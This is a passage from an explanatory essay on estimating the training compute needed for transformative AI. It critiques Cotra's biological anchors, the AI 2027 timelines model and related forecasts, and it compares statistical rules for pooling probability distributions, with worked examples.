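Alexander thinks AlexNet-level classification was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the ways to save compute. Another possible explanation is that some improvements only help in large training runs. Hernandez and Brown couldn't have detected these, because matching a 2012 result takes very little compute by later standards.

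Some readers saw the weakness early. Alexander quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things and had based an important forecast on one paper about image classifiers. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed. He also pointed out that it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices, where it should have used distributions. As a result, the report was overconfident and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

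Crox's revised version of Davidson's model puts full automation at about 2030. Crox made two changes to the model, although Alexander presents the new date as the result of putting in Epoch AI's numbers. The first change, faster growth in compute and algorithms, moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034 on its own. The second was to assume that the systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which Crox admitted was hard to support with data. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude of compute between 1% and full automation, so starting from 2.5% lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Both changes together gave late 2028, and allowing for limits on spending and for a range of scenarios moved the average to 2030. About half of the shift therefore comes from measured trends, and the other half from a judgement about how useful AI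 was in 2024.

The trends themselves are also open to dispute. Alexander treats 3.0 as the observed rate of algorithmic progress, but it is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, with an interval from 1.5 to 64. If Patel and Han's 1.57 were closer to the truth at the frontier, Cotra's 1.3 would have been a small mistake, and other things, such as reinforcement learning and faster growth in physical compute, would have to explain why AI improved so quickly. Epoch AI's fivefold figure for physical compute is above the 3.6-fold in Crox's comparison. Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure is probably too low for large runs, so this reading is unlikely, but the data don't exclude it.

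It is also too early to say that the forecast of the 2050s was wrong. Alexander's main evidence is that informed opinion now favours earlier dates, and he likes Crox's 2030 partly because it matches that opinion. Only the inputs have been tested against events. Cotra forecast spending and prices well and algorithmic progress badly, and most of her errors made her forecast later. Her compute requirement for 2020 has been tested only at its lower end, where no large run since then has produced transformative AI.

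## How to judge what weight each estimate deserves

Most estimates of the compute requirement have hardly been tested against events, so the weight each one deserves depends mainly on how it was made. Useful questions are whether the estimate rests on a mechanism, which input changes the answer most, whether it gives a bound on the requirement or a likely value, whether anyone has checked it against events, and whether it shares inputs with the other estimates.

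### Questions to ask about any estimate

A mechanism is a reason to expect that what a forecaster measures will bring about the result. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of Cotra's report, gives an example of a forecast without one. A Victorian scientist wants to know when ships will travel through space. Because the Moon already does, he asks when ships will be as big as the Moon. Ships have been doubling in length about every 18 years, and starting from a 200-metre ship in 1858 he gets 2052, which was also Cotra's median. Alexander admits to fudging the numbers. The trend is real, but size isn't what gets a ship into space. Compute estimates have better support, because larger training runs have produced better models fairly regularly for years. This is good evidence that more compute helps, but weaker evidence that a model the size of a brain is enough.

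Varying one input at a time across its plausible range shows which matters most. In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the horizon length, so her range of one second to 32 years changes the estimate by nine orders of magnitude. The brain's computing speed affects both the size of the model and the amount of data, so training compute scales with that speed to the power of 1.8, and Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude changes the estimate by about seven. Carlsmith also had much more evidence for his range than Cotra had for hers, so the horizon length deserves the most suspicion.

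Changing several inputs at once can hide the effect of the most important one. In 2022 Alexander simultaneously adjusted the weights on Cotra's anchors, the spending ceiling, economic growth, the price of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress. The median only moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward, while lower spending and slower price falls push it back, so the combined result hid the effect of the input that later turned out to be the most wrong.

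A bound is a claim that the compute requirement probably lies below (or above) some amount. The evolution estimate of 1e41 FLOP could be a correct upper bound whether the true requirement is 1e28 or 1e40, so it is a reason to put little probability above 1e41 but not to move the median towards it.

### Counting one estimate twice

Shared inputs are easy to miss, because the origin of a number is often lost when somebody puts it into a new model. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* uses 10^36.5 FLOP (about 3e36) as the training compute needed to automate every task, with a range from 1e33 to 1e41. Both the central figure and the range come from Cotra's 2020 report, so GATE is not a second source for the requirement.

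Other inputs have related origins. GATE's figure for the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks starts from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s. In one argument about the limits of algorithmic progress, GATE compares Cotra's 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime with the 1e36 FLOP in Davidson's extension of her model.

The geometric mean of Cotra's 10^36.5, GATE's 10^36.5 and an independent estimate of 1e30 is about 2e34 FLOP. Counting Cotra's figure only once gives 2e33, so the double counting raises the result by a factor of about ten.

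GATE's figure also seems to carry the wrong date. The model measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025, but Cotra's distribution is for those of 2020, and GATE's explanation of the input mentions no conversion. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, converting it would lower the central figure to about 1e34. (None of this is a flaw in GATE's economics. Users can change the requirement, and the model then works out what follows from it.)

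The table applies the questions to the main kinds of estimate.

| Estimate | Mechanism | Input that matters most | Bounds or locates? | Checked against events? | Shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network | Compute and data improve models; the brain sets the size | Horizon length | Locates roughly | At the low end only | Carlsmith's brain figure |
| Human lifetime | Learning as efficient as a child's | Allowance for less efficient learning | Locates | Yes, and mostly too low | Carlsmith's brain figure |
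| Genome | Compact recipe for a brain | Horizon length and parameter count | Locates | Hardly | Brain figure and Cotra's data rule |
| Evolution | Repeating a search that worked | Hidden luck, and savings from a better search | Upper bound | No | Few |
| Direct Approach | Imitating experts takes competence | Slowdown factor and passage length | Soft upper bound | Only the scaling law, over a short range | Chinchilla scaling law |
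| Task time horizons | Two trends that have risen together | Choice of tasks | Locates | Often, but over short periods | Trends in compute |
| Expert judgement | Often unstated | Growth path used to turn dates into compute | Locates dates | Near-term forecasts, often too low | Often the models above |

No estimate does well on every criterion. The estimate from time horizons is tied most closely to observed events but has the weakest causal explanation behind it. The estimate from evolution is the most independent of the others but gives only a bound on the compute needed.

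### Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on biological anchors, which Alexander's review quotes at length, mostly attacks the mechanism. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on the brain's processing power and the growth of computing power. Computers reached the power he had projected for 2010 two years early, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out training, but Yudkowsky thinks the more basic problem is that Moravec never had a good reason to expect an AI to need about as much processing power as a brain.

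Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. Nobody knows how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought, and he argues that we therefore can't use one to learn about the other.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if the evidence for it were like the evidence for compute. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, and show insect-like abilities when using about as much power as an insect. The disagreement is about how closely ability is related to computation, which evidence can settle. That evidence is good for comparisons between smaller and larger models, but poor for comparisons of models with bees and mice. Yudkowsky's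 objection therefore does little to undermine the scaling trends, but it is a serious reason to doubt that transformative AI requires a model about the size of a brain.

He also argues that new methods will make the calculation obsolete. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, applied to the past, implies that the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, and he finds this implication absurd.

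In the discussion that followed, Mark Xu suggested that any algorithm benefits from extra compute only up to a point, and that much of a new algorithm's value comes from moving that point. Christiano's chess calculations fit this well. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, and modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. At the 2015 standard of play, however, software matters much more, because the old programs basically can't reach it however much hardware they have.

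This is a problem for estimates of compute requirements because no existing algorithm has reached the standard of transformative AI, so no finite amount of compute may be enough with the algorithms of 2020. A steady rate of algorithmic progress also can't describe a change from impossible to feasible. Cotra recognised breakthroughs of this kind in a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but a median in FLOP doesn't show them.

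New methods needn't bring the date forward. Deep learning took more compute than Moravec had imagined, and the next method might take even more. Yudkowsky expects new methods to take less because they will make training more like childhood, in which a child learns a great deal from little experience, than like evolution, which found good designs by blind chance. That shift seems likely, but we can't tell from his argument by how many orders of magnitude it would reduce the compute needed.

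### Bounding the answer

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes most of the weaknesses that critics point out. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on very long tasks in a single enormous run. He expects narrower systems to spread, bring in data and money, and gradually become more general. Cotra's method also leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, and he doesn't think it is comparable to a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature.

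He uses it to decide which probabilities are defensible:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

The figure for 2060 is based on Cotra's projection that developers could by then afford about the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and on developers having had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles.

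This is a sensible way to use a rough model, but the bounds have weaknesses too. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questions even the bound from evolution. To repeat evolution's search, an engineer has to specify a space of possible designs that contains a good one and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that. Evolution already had such a space in genomes that could build brains. An engineer who chose the wrong space could use 1e41 FLOP searching it and find nothing.

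Any error in the growth rates also shifts a bound on dates. At 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cotra expected after 2025, effective compute grows by about 15 orders of magnitude in 40 years. At the 10.7-fold rate measured for the early 2020s, the same growth takes 15 years. Money and chip production may prevent that rate from lasting, but if it held, developers would have the compute that Karnofsky associated with 2060 by about 2035. His 50% doesn't simply move to 2035, because they would have had 15 years instead of 40 to solve the other problems. But his limit of 50% for 2036 is much harder to defend than it was.

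### What the model hangs on

Nostalgebraist, the blogger who criticised Cotra's treatment of algorithms, also argued more generally that her elaborate model added little to its assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it does, somebody can eventually afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast makes assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date from this one.

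The objection applies only to the date, because a requirement of 3e34 FLOP doesn't change with the price of computation. But nostalgebraist's broader point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly known numbers, applies to both the date and the requirement. The date depended on the rate of algorithmic progress, which he mentioned only briefly, and the requirement depends on horizon length, which no measurement since 2020 has settled.

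### The argument in 2026

Alexander partly defends Cotra, arguing that one bad input spoiled a largely sound model. He thinks her strange anchors did little harm because the high and low ones cancel out. If you keep only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the forecast barely changes.

Critics soon replied that this kind of averaging requires the estimates to come from a sound process. Averaging works when several noisy methods measure the same thing, or when a forecaster can't decide between a few sensible possibilities. If the list includes the computation of every nematode that ever lived, the critics see a reason to distrust the process that produced it, and therefore even the entries that look reasonable.

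The evolution anchor is a legitimate upper bound, and including it doesn't make the brain-based estimates any worse. But the critics are right that it proves little if the extreme anchors cancel out, since this shows only that the median is stable when you remove them. The remaining anchor could still be wrong by five orders of magnitude, and the median would be just as stable.

They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has already arrived. Alexander sees no break with deep learning and considers the reasoning models of 2024 a modest change in the trend. One critic considers them exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A defender of Cotra answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't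 replace many orders of magnitude of training compute. An estimate of training compute depends more on how much training the reasoning can replace than on whether reasoning counts as a new method.

One commenter suggested that social pressure shaped Cotra's result. The commenter thought that if she had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The commenter accused her of the motivated thinking that most people do, not of deceit. Part of the evidence was her 2022 revision, which listed about five changes that brought the date forward. She attributed these changes largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

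Alexander had considered this and come to believe it less. He said Cotra had little freedom over algorithmic progress because only one study of it existed, and that rounding its result in the other direction would still have given a date much too late. Neither reply is quite right. Cotra's report mentions an earlier study of six fields, which she chose not to examine in detail. Using the rate for image classifiers without slowing it down would have moved her median from about 2050 to about 2043, by the same rough calculation from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon requirement. That is still late by the standards of 2026, but it is about seven years earlier.

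We can't observe a forecaster's motives, but we can check which way their discretionary choices moved the date. Cotra slowed algorithmic progress and added three orders of magnitude to the lifetime anchor, which both delay the date. But she also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, when it had recently been taking three or four, and that developers would eventually spend 1% of GDP on a single training run, which both bring the date forward. This mixture shows no clear sign of pressure towards a respectable answer, though it doesn't rule it out, since such pressure could work in both directions. In another commenter's experience, adjusting forecasts for people's supposed motives is easy to justify and usually misleading. It is more useful to undo each discretionary choice in turn and see how far the date moves.

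### Precise output from weak inputs

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. An accompanying timelines model forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons. Across many simulations, its median was August 2027 using the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters.

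A blogger and computational physicist known as titotal went through the code. The model gave a weight of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the whole infinite series of doublings adds up to

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. It reaches a working month after about 28 months if it starts at 15 minutes, and after about 45 months if it starts at 15 billionths of a second. Since the present abilities of AI make so little difference to the date, the model's forecast depends mostly on the 10% figure, for which the forecasters had given little reason and no range.

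The data couldn't determine the number either. Titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's eleven points and could hardly tell the fits apart, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters also disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which one put at six weeks and the other at ten years.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) concedes several mistakes. Correcting the errors found by titotal and another critic, plus a few others, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the shift in the median. Both critics received $500.

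They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point if such an AI is possible. Long tasks also draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one task should carry over to others. These are decent arguments that growth will speed up eventually, but they don't show that it was already speeding up in 2025 or that 10% is the right figure.

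With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve also matched past data much better, while the plain exponential did worse. The authors called this luck, because they hadn't compared the model with past data before publishing it. Anyone building a model can make that comparison before publishing. Here it would have exposed the bug, although there were too few data points to tell which curve was better.

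Their main defence is that people have to act on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is relying on a forecast about AI even if they refuse to make one, and the authors think a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* argues similarly, praising titotal's technical work but finding him too confident in the philosophical conclusions he drew from it. This is a good reason to build such models and publish the code, but it doesn't justify much confidence in a median stated to the month when ordinary corrections can move it by more than two years.

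### When judgement should overrule a calculation

Expert judgement should override a bottom-up estimate when the expert can name something the calculation leaves out. Hobbhahn, for example, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He identified the input and the direction of the error, so anyone could change the number and see how the estimate changed. Someone who has built training environments may know that some kinds of research task have no usable feedback. That would be a reason to lengthen the horizon, or to raise the probability that no amount of compute is enough.

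Some omissions, such as the time it takes to build those environments, affect only the date. Changing the compute requirement to account for them can give the right date, but it makes the requirement wrong for any other use.

Explicit inputs also let experts correct each other. Kokotajlo disagreed strongly with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. When he looked through the details, he found that Sanders expected a transformative system to need 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more compute to run than GPT-4, so they could then argue about that number.

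An expert's judgement deserves less weight when the expert has had no feedback on similar questions, gives no reasons, or took the opinion from the model. Cotra's median of 2052 matched the Metaculus median in early 2022, but the Metaculus forecasters could have read her report. The researchers who gave 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey answered before she wrote it, so their answer is better evidence of independent agreement.

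Forecasters can share a habit even when they work independently. Yudkowsky cites "Platt's law", the joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. When Matthew Barnett plotted a collection of past forecasts and removed those for dates after 2100, the median was 25 years away, which fits the joke only loosely. The habit could still explain some of the agreement on dates around 2050. It affects estimates of FLOP much less, because there is no customary answer to that question, which is another reason to ask experts about compute directly.

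### A baseline without brains or experts

Davidson's semi-informative priors, which he developed at Open Philanthropy separately from his model of takeoff speeds, show what to believe before using any of this evidence. Imagine someone who knows how long people have been trying to build general AI, and that they haven't succeeded, but nothing about brains, scaling laws or expert opinion. The method treats each year of effort, or each increase in research or compute, as a trial that might succeed. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/k, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

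1 / (k + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (k + n + m − 1)

With k = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of an event that has never happened. It starts at even odds, which is far too hopeful for a very ambitious technology, so Davidson chose much larger values of k after looking at how often other ambitious research aims had succeeded.

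Suppose the trials are calendar years since 1956, when the field of AI got its name, and k is 300. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. With k = 100 it is 5.6%, and with Laplace's rule 12%. The choice of k matters a lot and is still a judgement, but it doesn't depend on any theory of AI.

For a compute requirement, each trial can be one order of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 20 trials so far and k is also 20. The chance that the next order of magnitude is enough is then 1/40, or 2.5%, and the chance that one of the next four is enough is 4/43, or about 9%.

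This baseline ignores a great deal. For example, it counts the models of 2026 as failures just like the programs of 1960, although the recent models can do work that takes a person days. It still helps show how strong the evidence for an estimate needs to be. Adjusted to 2026 algorithms, assuming efficiency triples each year, Cotra's medium-horizon median is 4e31 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude above a frontier run of 3e27. Someone who fully accepts that estimate gives a 50% chance that 4e31 is enough, while the baseline gives 9%. The evidence about brains, data and horizons has to justify the difference, and the less of it a reader believes, the closer their probability should stay to 9%.

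## How to combine the estimates into one distribution

After restating every estimate for the same year's algorithms, a forecaster still has to merge several distributions over log FLOP into one, and statisticians have several rules for doing this. In the example below, the median hardly depends on the rule, but the probability that a modest amount of compute is enough for transformative AI varies by a factor of about seventy.

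### Three rules and what they assume

Estimate i has weight wᵢ and gives probability density pᵢ(x) to a requirement of 10^x FLOP. The weights add up to 1.

The linear pool is a weighted average:

p(x) = w₁ · p₁(x) + … + wₙ · pₙ(x)

A linear pool is the correct rule if exactly one of the estimates is right, nobody knows which, and each weight is the probability that its estimate is the right one. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research, notes that the result can have fat tails and several peaks even when every component is a simple bell curve. The textbook chapter *Forecasting* gives the example of combining a forecast of 3 to 4 years with one of 1.5 to 2 years, and suggests that the result might be 2 to 3 years with wider intervals. A linear pool of those two forecasts would instead leave most of its probability on the original ranges and little in between.

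The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average:

p(x) = c · p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant c makes the total probability 1. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the rule as averaging the experts' evidence. The rule suits estimates that draw on the same information and are all partly right about what that information means.

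Multiplication is for estimates that each bring independent evidence about one quantity:

p(x) = c · p₁(x) · … · pₙ(x) / p₀(x)^(n − 1)

Here p₀ is the prior, what everyone believed before seeing their own evidence. Each estimate includes the prior once, so the product includes it n times, and the formula divides out the extra copies. The choice of prior can change the result a great deal. In an example from the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. Their combined evidence implies a probability of 10% if they both started from 50%, but 50% if they both started from 10%.

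Suppose three estimates are bell curves over log₁₀ FLOP, with invented means of 36, 32 and 30, standard deviations of 3, 2 and 4, and weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying the curves doesn't use the weights, and we use a flat prior for it here.

| Rule | Median requirement | Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | Chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough | Chance that 1e38 FLOP isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
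| Linear pool | 1e33 | 3.8 | 7% | 11% |
| Logarithmic pool | 9e32 | 2.5 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Multiplication | 6e32 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

For bell curves, anyone can check the spreads by hand:

linear: σ² = Σ wᵢ · (σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)²) = 8.4 + 5.8 = 14.2

logarithmic: 1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ² = 0.157

multiplication: 1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ² = 0.424

In the linear formula, 8.4 is the average of the estimates' own variances and 5.8 comes from the distance between their means. The other two formulas don't contain the means, so the logarithmic pool would still have a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude if the three estimates had centred on 1e50, 1e32 and 1e10 FLOP. Estimates that disagree that much probably have error bars that are too narrow, and only the linear pool gets wider as the estimates move apart.

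Under the other two rules, it also holds that if even one estimate assigns zero probability to a range of compute, the combined distribution does too, regardless of the other estimates. A forecaster who has cut off part of one distribution to account for training runs that didn't produce transformative AI should therefore make the same cut in all of them.

### Which rule forecasts best

One argument for the logarithmic pool is that it responds more to confident forecasts than the linear pool does. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) has an example in which one expert gives an outcome a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. The linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. If the first expert is well calibrated, they must have had very strong evidence to say 0.1%, while the second apparently had none, so 3% makes more sense.

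Logarithmic pooling also typically does better than linear pooling on real data, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which cites a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues. That study pooled answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) also gives a theoretical argument against the linear pool. It proves that if all the forecasts are realistic, meaning that their stated uncertainty matches their errors on average, their linear pool is underconfident, and the more they disagree, the more underconfident it is. If the three spreads here were already realistic, adding the disagreement (the 5.8 in the formula above) would count some of the uncertainty twice. The paper also considers averaging the quantiles instead (the 10th percentiles with each other, the medians with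 each other, and so on), which is better calibrated than the linear pool but still not properly calibrated. For the three estimates here, quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 2.8 and a 3% chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) recommends correcting the linear pool by passing its cumulative probabilities through an adjustable curve, which can make the result narrower or wider. Setting the curve requires past forecasts and their outcomes. Weather forecasters have thousands of these, but no forecast of the compute needed for transformative AI has been resolved yet.

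The theorem also assumes that the forecasts are realistic. If they are overconfident, the extra width is useful, and *Forecast combinations* cites Stephen Hora's 2004 work showing that the linear pool can then be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. Estimates of compute requirements are probably overconfident, because Cotra and the superforecasters both used inputs that proved to be well off within a few years.

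*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the more basic objection that averaging log odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome a probability of 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of A depends on whether anybody asked about B and C.

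This is a small problem for a distribution over log FLOP. Pooling whole densities, as in the table, always gives a total probability of 1. Taking the geometric mean of the odds at each threshold separately gives 2.0% at 1e28 FLOP instead of 2.4%, so forecasters should say which version they used.

The discussion under that post has good examples for both sides. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10, so the average probability is 1 in 100 and tickets look well worth buying. Another participant simulated experts who all watch the same evidence but stop at different times. Averaging log odds performed best, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had watched longest. The post's reply to such cases is that log odds have no limit, so one unreliable source can shift the average by any amount.

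The evidence for the logarithmic pool comes mostly from people who read the same news and answer questions that resolve within months. It therefore suits a panel of experts who have all read the same reports. Estimates based on the brain, a scaling law and task horizons are more like rival theories, so the linear pool is the better default for combining them, with the logarithmic pool as a check. Multiplying the distributions requires independent evidence and trustworthy error bars, and the estimates of compute requirements have neither.

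### Cotra's weights

Cotra used a linear pool of seven distributions, one for each of her six anchors and one for the possibility that none of them is right.

| Starting point | Weight | Chance that this or something cheaper works |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 80% |
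| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | 10% | |

The right-hand column is closer to how she thought. She began by estimating a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of compute, or less, would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal nervous systems perform in one second, so if machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. She also thought that hardly any experts had considered a training run of the evolution anchor's size, so someone can be very pessimistic about machine learning and still have no firm view on whether 1e41 FLOP would be enough.

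Next she gave an 80% probability that training the long-horizon network, or something that needs less compute, would be enough. She regarded the long-horizon estimate as the default view, erring on the cautious side, because it allows no shortcuts around the long horizon. The estimate could still be too low if training kept getting stuck on mediocre solutions, or if the model had to be far larger than a brain. She could see how someone might put the probability at one third, but not much lower.

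She then divided the 80%. She gave the medium horizon the most because tasks lasting hours or days seemed much more useful than tasks lasting minutes, and because shortening a horizon of many months by two or three orders of magnitude seemed easier than shortening it by five or six. She gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. The 15% for the long horizon and the 10% for evolution were what remained.

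Cotra's 10% weight on evolution is the probability that much less compute than evolution used would not be enough. It is not her probability that the argument from evolution is sound, since she was fairly sure that evolution's amount of compute would be enough.

### The cheapest route that works

Because the requirement is a minimum, it equals the compute for the cheapest route to a transformative system. When the routes are independent, the chance that 10^x FLOP is enough for at least one of them is

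1 − (1 − F₁(x)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(x))

where Fᵢ(x) is the chance that it's enough for route i.

If the three invented curves instead describe three separate routes, each certain to work at some amount of compute, the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough rises from 7% to 33%, and the median falls from 1e33 to about 3e29 FLOP. Correlation between the routes makes little difference here. Even if their compute requirements always rose and fell together, the median would increase only to 1e30 FLOP, the lowest of the three routes' medians.

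The result depends heavily on whether the routes work at all. If they have independent chances of 40%, 40% and 20% of ever working, there is a 29% chance that none of them does. The median is then about 1e34, slightly above the linear pool's.

Before combining two estimates, a forecaster has to decide whether they measure the compute needed for the same route to transformative AI or for different routes. The Direct Approach gives two estimates for the same route, one with the printed constants and one with the corrected ones. Imitating experts and rerunning evolution are different routes. An extrapolation of METR's time horizons doesn't quite fit either category, because it follows whatever developers happen to be doing.

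A linear pool can still combine estimates for different routes to transformative AI if each weight is the probability that the route is the one that works with the least compute, which is what Cotra tried to estimate. Weighting each route by its plausibility alone gives the wrong result. Three highly plausible routes should make a low compute requirement more likely than any one of them does, but an average can't be higher than the highest probability that goes into it.

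### How much to keep back for "none of these"

Cotra thought 25% would be a defensible share for "none of these", though she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. The share matters more than its size suggests. If each of her anchors is a bell curve with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude (a simplification, since her real distributions have different shapes), the mixture has these medians with 2020 algorithms:

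| Share for "none of these" | Median requirement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3e34 FLOP |
| 10% | 2e35 |
| 25% | 6e36 |

Going from 10% to 25% raises the median by about one and a half orders of magnitude, even with the same beliefs about brains, genomes and data.

She couldn't say how much compute that last case would take, so she represented it with an arbitrary curve in her charts. For her dates, she assumed it meant no transformative AI this century. It's simplest to pool only the other estimates, then multiply every cumulative probability by the share left for them. If "none of these" gets 10%, the multiplier is 0.9, and with the invented estimates the linear pool's 7.2% at 1e28 FLOP becomes 6.5%. The logarithmic pool requires this separation, because any estimate that gave "none of these" zero probability would otherwise make its pooled probability zero.

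### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's 2023 review of forecasts is unusual in showing every weight. It combines dates, not compute requirements. Eight staff members estimated the probability that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and the probability that each forecaster was well calibrated.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | Range among staff |
|---|---|---|---|
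| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Insights | 8% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 |
| **Judgement** | | | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
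| Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

(The phase transitions model looks at how often the world economy has switched to a faster mode of growth. The insights model counts past discoveries in AI and guesses what fraction of the necessary ones people have made. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and simulating it.)

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool, reasoning that each model starts from different assumptions and its weight represents the chance that those assumptions hold. It combined the judgements with the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already taken everything into account. The resulting probability of transformative AI by 2050 was 27% for the models and 57% for the judgements.

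Recomputing the models' figure from the rounded numbers in the table gives 29% with the linear pool and 24% with the geometric mean of odds. The 29% differs from the published 27% probably because Epoch AI averaged smooth curves it had fitted to the forecasts. The fitting would also explain why the published average for 2030 is 8%, although no model gives more than 8% and most give less. For the judgements, both rules give 57% because the forecasts are so close together.

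The models' combined probability of transformative AI by 2050 depends more on the weights than on the aggregation rule, although Epoch AI warned that the combined dates are sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". Changing the rule moves the probability by five percentage points. Replacing the average weights with one staff member's gives a probability between 16% and 41%, depending on the person. The person with the lowest result gave the biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and the person with the highest gave them 0.83, though both worked at the same small institute and had read the same reports.

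The linear pool isn't a perfect fit for these models, because their assumptions don't exclude each other. The semi-informative priors, for example, are more a starting point for the other models than a rival to them. A reader commenting on Epoch's announcement of the review also raised the problem that models can describe separate routes to transformative AI. Whole brain emulation is one such route, and its model gives an 88% chance by 2100. Someone who thinks this model has a 70% chance of being right about emulation should put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 60% or more based on emulation alone, but giving the model a weight of 0.03 in the pool adds less than three percentage points.

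The models have a median of 2089 and the judgements have a median of 2045. Averaging the two would be a mistake because it would count the models twice. Epoch AI describes the models as roughly forming a prior, and the judgements as what people believe after considering everything, including the models.

All the inputs date from January 2023 or earlier, and the biological anchors still use Cotra's original rate of algorithmic progress. The 27% and the 57% illustrate the method and aren't a current forecast.

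### Estimates that share inputs

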